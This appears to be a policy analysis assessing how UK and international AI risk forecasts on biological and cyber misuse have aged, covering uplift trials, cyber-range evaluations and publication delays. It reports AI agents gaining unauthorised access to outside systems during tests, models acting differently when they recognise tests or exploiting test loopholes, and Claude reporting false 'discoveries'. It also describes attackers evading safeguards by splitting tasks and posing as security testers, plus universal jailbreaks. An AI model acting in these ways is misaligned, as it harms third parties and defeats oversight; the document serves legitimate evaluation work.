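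Tacit knowledge is more contentious, and the trial provides some support for both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. On the other hand, only nine of 153 people completed the whole core sequence, even with two months, a good laboratory and unlimited attempts.

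*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that the biosecurity field relies too much on attackers' inexperience. Olvera holds that nearly every step requires practical experience, and that the trial covered only a fraction of what a weapon would require, since it involved a pathogen simpler than influenza and no attempt at deployment. They disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. The same barrier can hinder an ambitious attack much more than a crude one, and officials didn't specify in 2023 which kind they meant.

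Annex B's remark that the barriers "have been falling" has therefore held up better than a firm statement in either direction would have. It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to AI, because people in the trial learned some of the supposedly tacit skills from videos.

### How successive international reports worded the risk

The *International AI safety report* of January 2025 said growing evidence showed AI "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts. It called the real-world impact unclear because much of the evidence is secret and the law often prohibits the relevant tests. It also said models had improved substantially on tests of weapons-related expertise since the interim report of May 2024.

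The first Key Update came out in October as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Its wording is inconsistent on whether AI already increases biological threats or may do so in the future. The summary of risks states that AI capabilities "are uplifting" these threats, while the section on biology states that AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and describes the evidence as "limited and contested".

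By February 2026, the experts had become more definite about capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that AI systems could provide detailed information relevant to weapons development, and matched or exceeded experts on many tests of the relevant knowledge. UK officials had left open in 2023 whether AI systems would help more than web search. The 2026 report stated that controlled studies and new tests suggested "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", but that larger studies were needed to confirm this.

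Elsewhere in the same chapter, they called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed" and mentioned a study, part-funded by the industry's Frontier Model Forum, whose results were not yet out. This was probably the Active Site trial, which the Forum helped fund and which appeared on 18 February. The trial was the larger study the experts had asked for, and it did not confirm the effect in laboratory work.

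The judgments of overall risk changed much less than the descriptions of capability. UK officials wrote in 2023 that experts disagreed about how large the risk was. The international reports called the impact "unclear" in January 2025 and described "substantial uncertainty" in February 2026. More tests of models won't necessarily resolve this uncertainty. Researchers who studied weapons development directly could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they use harmless substitutes and then have to argue about how closely those resemble what they replace.

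### Precautionary safeguards

Developers had to make decisions before the evidence was conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of measures that make the model harder to steal and harder to use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for these measures, but it couldn't rule this out. It based the decision partly on its own trials. Zhang and colleagues recount that participants with the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, though such trials typically had only eight to ten participants.

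OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as having "High capability" in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after tests triggered an early warning.

These decisions show that the companies could no longer use biology test scores to rule out that their models give novices a dangerous amount of help. They do not prove that the models give that much help. While models scored below experts on the tests, a company could argue that they were unlikely to be of much use to a novice. Once models outscored the experts, the scores no longer supported that argument, and there was not yet a laboratory trial to replace them.

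The safeguards still had a purpose after the null result of February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, argued that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because the filters take months to develop.

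The trial also left out people with training. In *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully viable. These tasks were also written, so the gap between protocols and experiments may apply here too. But trained biologists are better placed than novices to notice bad advice and carry out good advice, so the novice trial can't be used to dismiss this result.

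Safeguards have improved unevenly. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Breaking one leading system's protections against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes. Breaking those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can also cheaply remove its trained refusals.

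The uplift figures mostly describe models without working safeguards, or people who got past them, which affects how "still limited" should be read. The risk to the public also depends on how many people would try, which models they could get, and whether a filter would stop them.

### Where the 2023 claims stand

The 2023 claim that models had "some ability" went out of date around the middle of 2024, when a model first beat AISI's experts at troubleshooting. The claim is still technically true of a model that outperforms a PhD-level scientist, but a developer who used it as a baseline would be looking for the first signs of a skill that every frontier model AISI tested in 2025 already had.

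The first part of the claim about the evidence, that studies did not control for web search, stopped being true in January 2024. The second part concerned whether AI adds anything to web search. It is now fairly clear that AI adds a lot for written work. For novices doing laboratory work, the best estimate is a modest benefit, but there may be none. No comparable trial has yet tested experienced people in a laboratory, and experts writing in 2026 disagreed about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained people more efficient.

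The claim that the impact was "still limited" is the hardest to test. No attack of this kind is known to have used AI, but successful biological attacks are so rare that the absence of one involving AI proves little, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains. Officials also didn't say what they would have counted as more than limited.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A doubling would follow, for example, if a quarter of the risk grew in proportion to novices' laboratory success and the rest didn't change (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but the arithmetic shows how someone can expect much better AI help in the laboratory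 and still expect a smaller change in the overall danger. The pooled estimate for the models of mid-2025 was 1.42, far below five. We can't tell from the published trial whether the models of late 2026 are closer to five.

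## Cyber forecasts with an end date, and how they turned out

Official cyber forecasts are easier to check than the 2023 judgment on biological weapons, because most have an end date and several state their odds using a term from the probability yardstick.

### Full automation of hacking by 2025

In Annex B, the UK government judged it unlikely (25–35%) that generative AI would "fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The best evidence on whether it did comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a spying operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic believes to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

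They built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program split each attack into small technical jobs, such as mapping a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude without revealing the attack's overall purpose. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. People picked the targets and made the main decisions: whether to go from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the systems behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

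Those minutes matter more than their length suggests, because the attack needed that approval to go ahead. Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The company could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so the human share may have been larger.

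Full automation therefore probably didn't happen in time, whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of that year. The term "computer hacking" is ambiguous, however. If officials meant that AI would replace human hackers in general, the 2025 case falls far short of that. If one simple attack run by AI from start to finish would have been enough, it may have happened unnoticed. Officials probably meant something closer to the first, because the sentence follows a passage about faster and larger-scale intrusion as a whole.

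### Open-source models and novel malware

The UK government also judged open-source models "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. That forecast held, at least for cyber. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The most capable models in its tests had consistently been closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by six to ten months among those released between January and September 2025.

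By mid-2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats the result on longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also did much better on the short tasks than on the long ones.

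The open models were cheaper, too. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI tried few ways of improving the open models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimates what they can do.

If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, an open model with similar cyber skills would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because its results don't show whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

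The third forecast is hard to check because of its wording. Officials wrote that, in the period to 2025, criminals would be "less likely to successfully exploit generative AI to create novel malware" (malicious software). "Less likely" isn't a term on the yardstick. In context, it compares malware with scams, fraud and voice cloning, which the UK government thought criminals were "highly likely" to speed up with AI, so almost any probability below 80% would fit. Officials also didn't say whether "novel" meant newly written code or a new kind of attack.

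The limited evidence favours the forecast. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", which is a lower bar. The espionage group relied mostly on open-source security tools, although Claude did write some custom exploit code. But the group was state-sponsored, so the case is weak evidence about criminals. By November 2026, the NCSC had still not seen AI make a new class of attack possible in the real world, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary of the NCSC's annual review by the technology trade association techUK.

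### The NCSC's two-year forecast of January 2024

In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". This forecast probably held. The espionage campaign took place about nine months after the forecast's end date. In spring 2024, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. Some doubt remains because the NCSC didn't define "more advanced uses" and outsiders can't see secret state operations.

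The NCSC's table of expected uplift covers a longer period, the two years to January 2026, which includes the campaign. For highly capable states, the NCSC expected "uplift" in exfiltration (stealing data) but only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement. Claude did both in the campaign. It sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers, much as the NCSC had predicted that AI would help attackers pick out valuable material. It also worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, so "minimal uplift" looks too low for lateral movement.

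However, the case doesn't refute the table. Uplift is the difference between what attackers can do with AI and without it, and nobody knows how far this well-resourced group would have got without Claude. The NCSC had also written that lateral movement would keep relying on human expertise in the near term, and in this case people did approve the use of stolen credentials.

The NCSC's forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. The NCSC expected only attackers with expertise, money and high-quality training data to benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks to 2025. The espionage group had money and skill, but it used a commercial model and ordinary tools, and Anthropic mentions no special training data. The NCSC had allowed for this, judging it a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that the barriers would matter less as better models spread. A developer who now treats training data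 as the main obstacle would be relying on the part of the NCSC's reasoning that has weakened most.

The forecast also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, which is when AISI's faster trend in cyber skills begins. But the NCSC gave only one example of transformative AI, artificial general intelligence, and set no test for a breakthrough, so people who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about whether the assumption failed.

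### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

In May 2025, the NCSC wrote that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027". It added that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". The espionage campaign four months later fits both statements, because the people involved had to approve the main steps and check the AI's claims, some of which were false.

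The 2026 tests are harder to reconcile with the forecast. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first scouting to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

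A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results from a newer version of the same model. It completed the chain in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress. A clearer sign is that the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

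Both simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, included no active defenders, and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. A model that succeeds three times in ten has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). But on a real network, a failed first attempt that sets off an alarm might get the attacker locked out before the second. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

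Whether these results count against the forecast depends on how three of its terms are read. If "development" includes building a system that works in a laboratory, AISI's results come close to contradicting the forecast, except that AISI supplied the access. If an "advanced" attack has to beat active defences, the results don't contradict it. "To 2027" could mean the first or the last day of that year, so in December 2026 the forecast has either a few weeks or more than twelve months left to run.

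In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. It is unclear from the NCSC's sentence whether an intrusion that no attacker planned should count.

The forecast period hasn't ended, but the odds it gave now look too low. They were reasonable when the NCSC published them in May 2025, because no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. The claim that skilled people "need" to stay involved has weakened most, because models in AISI's tests completed long attacks without help, at least where nobody was defending.

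### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If we take "unlikely" as 0.30, the middle of its range, the score is 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

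| Forecast | Probability used | Outcome by December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates hacking by 2025 (Annex B) | 0.30 | Probably didn't happen | 0.09 |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 (Annex B) | 0.15 | Didn't happen | 0.02 |
| Criminals create novel malware with AI by 2025 (Annex B) | None stated | Unclear | None |
| More advanced uses before 2025 (NCSC, January 2024) | 0.30 | Probably didn't happen | 0.09 |
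| Fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 (NCSC, May 2025) | 0.30 | Open | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The three forecasts that we can score average about 0.07. That is an excellent score but weak evidence of skill, because all three concern events that officials thought improbable and that apparently didn't happen. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have scored far better by giving each event a 1% chance. If the 2027 forecast turns out badly, the average of the four will rise to about 0.17.

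Even that wouldn't show that the NCSC is poorly calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. On such forecasts, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.49 about three times in ten and 0.09 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.21.

Suppose the events an agency calls "unlikely" happen either 30% or 60% of the time, and we think both rates are equally plausible. If one such event happens, the probability that the agency has the worse rate, 60%, rises from 50% to only 67%. Ten forecasts would give much stronger evidence. The chance of seven or more of the ten events happening would be about 1% at the 30% rate and about 38% at the 60% rate.

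This calculation assumes the ten events are independent, but the events in cyber forecasts are not. If AI improves faster than officials expected, several of their "unlikely" events may happen together, and those misses would all come from one mistake about the pace of progress. Ten cyber forecasts from the same year are therefore weaker evidence about calibration than ten forecasts on unrelated subjects.

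### How AISI's estimate of the trend aged

AISI's estimate of how fast cyber skills are growing went out of date sooner than any of these forecasts. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which it cut to 4.7 months in February 2026. By the time it published the new figure in May, two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

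Part of the revision probably comes from the choice of period. The 4.7-month figure covers growth since late 2024, whereas AISI's earlier series went back to 2023. Leaving out a slow early period shortens the doubling time even if recent progress hasn't changed. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model released before Mythos Preview. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. In its November 2025 summary of the espionage case, Anthropic reported that cyber capabilities had been doubling in six months on its own tests.

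Forecasts based on doubling times of eight and 4.7 months differ little at first, but the gap grows quickly. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Eighteen months of growth from there would give about 1 hour 16 minutes at the slower rate and 3 hours 48 minutes at the faster one.

AISI says it is unclear whether the two models above the trend are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend, and that its fitted curve is not a prediction or a law. It also has trouble measuring these models, because its set of short cyber tasks has only six that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process.

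That limit, 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), is meant to keep results comparable over time. Without it, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. So AISI can tell that the newest models are above the old trend, but not by how much. Worst-case plans should therefore allow for a figure below 4.7 months, but showing that progress has sped up again would require harder tests.

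Some people doubted that the jump was as big as Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but a poor one to doubt that cyber skills had jumped. If so, two companies had reached a similar level within weeks of each other. AISI had also tested both models itself.

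One of AISI's statements went out of date even faster than its trend. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower". In May, it reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had done so. The model's name hadn't changed, so readers of the April evaluation would have had no obvious reason to look for a new one. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

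### Official cyber assessments from June to December 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Richard Horne signed as head of the UK's NCSC, whose own assessment to 2027 was then more than 13 months old.

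The joint statement is more urgent than the NCSC's forecasts but harder to check, because the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave no probability and didn't say what would count as a transformation. Their practical advice goes out of date more slowly. They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and rehearse for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this was new.

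In June, the NCSC also judged it likely that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November, about 18 months after its assessment of the threat to 2027, it published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which assesses the threat to 2028.

Press accounts of the annual review that came out alongside it differ on how probable the forecast is. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC as calling it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says that such malware "will likely be used" in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. If no such attack happens, the Brier score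 will be about 0.72 for the first version and 0.42 for the second, taking the middle of each term's range (85% and 65%). Anyone who plans to score the forecast in 2028 should copy the NCSC's own words now.

Officials judged in Annex B that AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and this judgment has stayed almost the same since 2023. In January 2024, the NCSC expected improvements to existing techniques, and in its second assessment it judged the same "highly likely" to 2027. It again expected AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what hostile actors want in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review.

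The incident record supports this. techUK reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak credentials or tricking people. The record is incomplete, because victims don't report every attack and often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

The judgment may also have lasted because it is hard to disprove. An attack that uses an old technique a thousand times faster still counts as an existing technique, though defenders may have far less time to respond. The number of incidents is also a poor guide to whether the judgment is right. In 2024, the NCSC wrote that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively, but such attacks can also increase because organisations neglect their systems. Infosecurity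 Magazine reports that Horne put much of the blame on neglect in November 2026, when he criticised organisations for relying on "tech on the cheap".

In early December, about a month after its assessment to 2028, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Developers who use the November assessment as a baseline therefore need to check which of its judgments predate that step change.

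## Why official assessments lag behind the models they describe

When a government publishes an AI risk assessment, its evidence is usually one to three months old, and people then rely on the document for a year or more. Officials could remove some of this delay by working faster, but the rest would remain even if they published on the day they finished testing.

### From a model's release to a finished study

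Officials first have to choose which models to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. Testing every new model would have taken effort away from the models that are most informative about the frontier.

Testers then need access to the models, which AISI has no legal power to demand. It relies on companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Access can also depend on a foreign government. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release. By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits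 Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

If AISI waited to test the public version of a model, it would partly be measuring the safeguards, because public versions refuse many dangerous requests. For the December tests reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI had versions without cyber safeguards, but only from OpenAI. It expects to test other developers' models later, so for now a regulator can't tell from these results whether those models have the same skills.

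Testing a model is often quicker than measuring how people do on the same task. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short cyber tasks. Trials with human participants take longer still. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 but didn't publish the results until February 2026. Leaving out the comparison group would save time, but officials then couldn't measure uplift.

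### From the evidence cut-off to publication

An evidence cut-off is the date after which an assessment's writers stop considering new models and studies. Without one, any new paper could mean revising text that reviewers had already checked. But important evidence can appear after the cut-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes only evidence published before December 2025, so it had to leave out the results of the laboratory trial.

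Most of the drafting happens before the cut-off. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, about a year before publication, and ran until July. More than 30 writers produced early drafts, which outside specialists reviewed. Senior advisers, civil society groups, 18 companies, and experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the combined draft. Each round of review takes time, but without the specialists, one writer's misreading of a study could end up in a document that dozens of governments use.

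Officials also have to decide what to make public. The AI Security Institute withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and doesn't name the models behind most of its results. The NCSC uses classified intelligence, so it presumably has to check that its wording doesn't expose a source. Skipping these checks could give attackers useful information. But without model names, readers can't tell whether a later version has made a score obsolete.

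Some results are never published. The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress began asking why in August. The centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

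Publication dates tend to depend on summits rather than model releases, as they did for the UK's Bletchley Park papers. The *International AI safety report* appeared in an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and in full shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) announced the second edition on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India that month. A summit gives the writers a deadline and an audience, but a model released just afterwards may not be covered in a full edition for another year.

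### How long the delays are

| Document or estimate | End of evidence | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex A, from the UK government | September 2023 | October 2023 | About a month |
| *International AI safety report* | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 | Four to eight weeks |
| Trends report from the AI Security Institute | Models released up to October 2025 | 18 December 2025 | Seven to eleven weeks |
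| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | End of November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | Just over nine weeks |
| Cyber doubling time from AISI | February 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | 11 to 15 weeks |

The table gives ranges where dates are known only to the month. Its rows aren't fully comparable, because the cut-off for the trends report is based on when models were released, whereas the cut-offs for the two international reports are based on when evidence was published. A paper from November 2025 may describe a model released that spring, so the nine-week figure understates the age of the models in the 2026 edition.

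Annex A was the fastest document in the table, but that speed had drawbacks. GO-Science thanked its experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines" and acknowledged that many of the references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

A blog post, one of the shortest documents, had the longest delay, so the number of reviewers can't be the only cause. AISI's figure of 4.7 months dates from February, but Help Net Security didn't report on the post until 14 May. AISI may have waited so that it could include the two newer models that had exceeded the trend. It published the old estimate and the new results together, so the post didn't mislead anyone, but a company planning its defences in March had only the previous figure of eight months.

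All of these delays are short compared with how long people go on using the documents. The first international report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was published at most eight weeks later, but the second edition did not appear until almost 14 months after that cutoff.

After the December test results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Taken literally, that includes the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment, which it had replaced only the month before.

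### The late note on o3

An official assessment can fall behind within weeks. Writing on the *International AI safety report* finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, responded with a note at the front of it.

Bengio wrote that o3 performed significantly better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, it achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers that the risk assessments "should be read with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since they were written. He wrote that o3 might affect cyber and biological attacks, loss of control, jobs and energy use, but he had no information to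 confirm or rule out major new risks.

Adding a note was probably the best option. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, so revising the risk chapters in January would have meant relying mainly on the company's own scores. Bengio also cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

But his warning applies equally to every judgment in the report, including those that o3's results did not affect. A developer who had copied a sentence from the chapter on biological attacks would know that it might be out of date, but not whether it was. A list of the judgments that depended on the test scores o3 had beaten would have been more useful, and compiling it would not have required testing the model.

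### Models that officials can't see

Faster publication doesn't help with models that assessors haven't seen. In the UK government's Annex A (2023), GO-Science wrote that people inside AI companies may be more certain about what the next generation of models will do and when it will arrive, and that monitoring would remain difficult for everyone without access to models in development. OpenAI, for example, had test results for o3 about four months before the public could use it.

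GO-Science also listed obstacles that remain even with access: companies disclose little about their training data, experts disagree about how to measure progress, and testing tools are limited.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets some models before release, but a developer can change a model after AISI has tested it. Version changes also affect AISI's trend charts. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. If a model came out in early 2024 and AISI tested an improved version from late 2024, the chart makes the early model look better than it was and progress since then look slower. AISI says it may be underestimating the pace of progress in places for this reason.

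### Tests with weak tools and prompts

A score depends on both the model and elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out its abilities. The AI Security Institute measured the effect of elicitation by testing one leading model with two scaffolds. Its staff spent two weeks refining the second scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. They improved the tool the model used to run commands, added material such as known attack patterns to the model's instructions, and reorganised the scaffold to handle longer tasks.

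The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate with the better scaffold as with an unoptimised one. If cost is proportional to tokens, an attacker with the better scaffold would pay about an eighth as much for the same performance.

An assessment can underestimate what a model can do on the day it comes out, and the error can grow as users improve their scaffolds. AISI also often can't fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on examples of a task), whereas a determined attacker with an open-weight model can.

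AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens for each short cyber task has a similar effect. In the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under the 2.5 million limit, that run would have ended after about 3% of those tokens. AISI also says that a person guiding the model could have improved the results.

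Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this has become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. There is little evidence so far that models fail on purpose without being told to. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few recognised the test and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that concealed its reasoning.

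Some errors make models look stronger than they are. The 2026 report describes an "evaluation gap", in which test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Models can also exploit loopholes in a test, which raises their scores without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. The same score can therefore underestimate what a skilled attacker could get from a model and overestimate what an ordinary user will get. Publishing sooner corrects neither error, so officials need to state which of the two they are estimating.

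### Tests that run out of hard tasks

By May 2026, AISI's short cyber tasks, like METR's, were too easy to measure the strongest models. The institute then built a series of harder simulated networks. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

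Zero Energy still separates strong models from weaker ones, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Time and cost also still show how far GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although the success rate no longer does. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers can therefore get some more use out of such a test by recording how long each model takes to pass it and how much that costs.

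A perfect score also leaves some doubt about reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Replacing a test that has become too easy is slow because people have to design the tasks, build the systems and measure how long experts take. Five months is slightly longer than the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated in February, so a test that is only a little too hard for models when work starts may be too easy by the time it is ready. AISI said in May that it was adding active defenders to its simulations, which should make them harder and more realistic.

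### The case for slowness

Checking takes time, but it can prevent both false alarms and false reassurance. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design, but a router was still misconfigured. According to Help Net Security, the mistake let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed this along with the results. If it had published only the success rates, readers would have thought the models had passed a harder test than they did.

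Hurried documents are more likely to contain mistakes like Annex A's contradiction about human oversight. Errors matter more in a baseline than in an ordinary paper because developers who start from the baseline may copy them.

International review can also make a baseline acceptable to more people. A developer in one country and a regulator in another are more likely to start from the same document if neither sees it as the work of a rival government. China nominated an expert to the panel for both editions of the international report, so Chinese officials can't easily dismiss it as a purely Western view.

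This is much less than formal agreement, however. The panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave "technical feedback only", the writers had the final say, and the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The United States nominated an expert to the 2025 panel but isn't among the countries listed for 2026. That makes the second edition harder to treat as common ground in the United States, where it may matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are American.

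According to the UK government, delay mostly affects smaller developers and outside researchers, because the AI companies, security agencies and other governments that work with AISI hear its findings directly.

Publishing the 2026 edition on the day of its cut-off would have saved only about nine weeks. That is a poor reason to skip the review of a threat model, which changes slowly and which many developers may copy, but a better reason to publish a single measurement early. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time didn't need the approval of 30 countries, and a reader who got it in February could have used it for about two months before the April models made it out of date.

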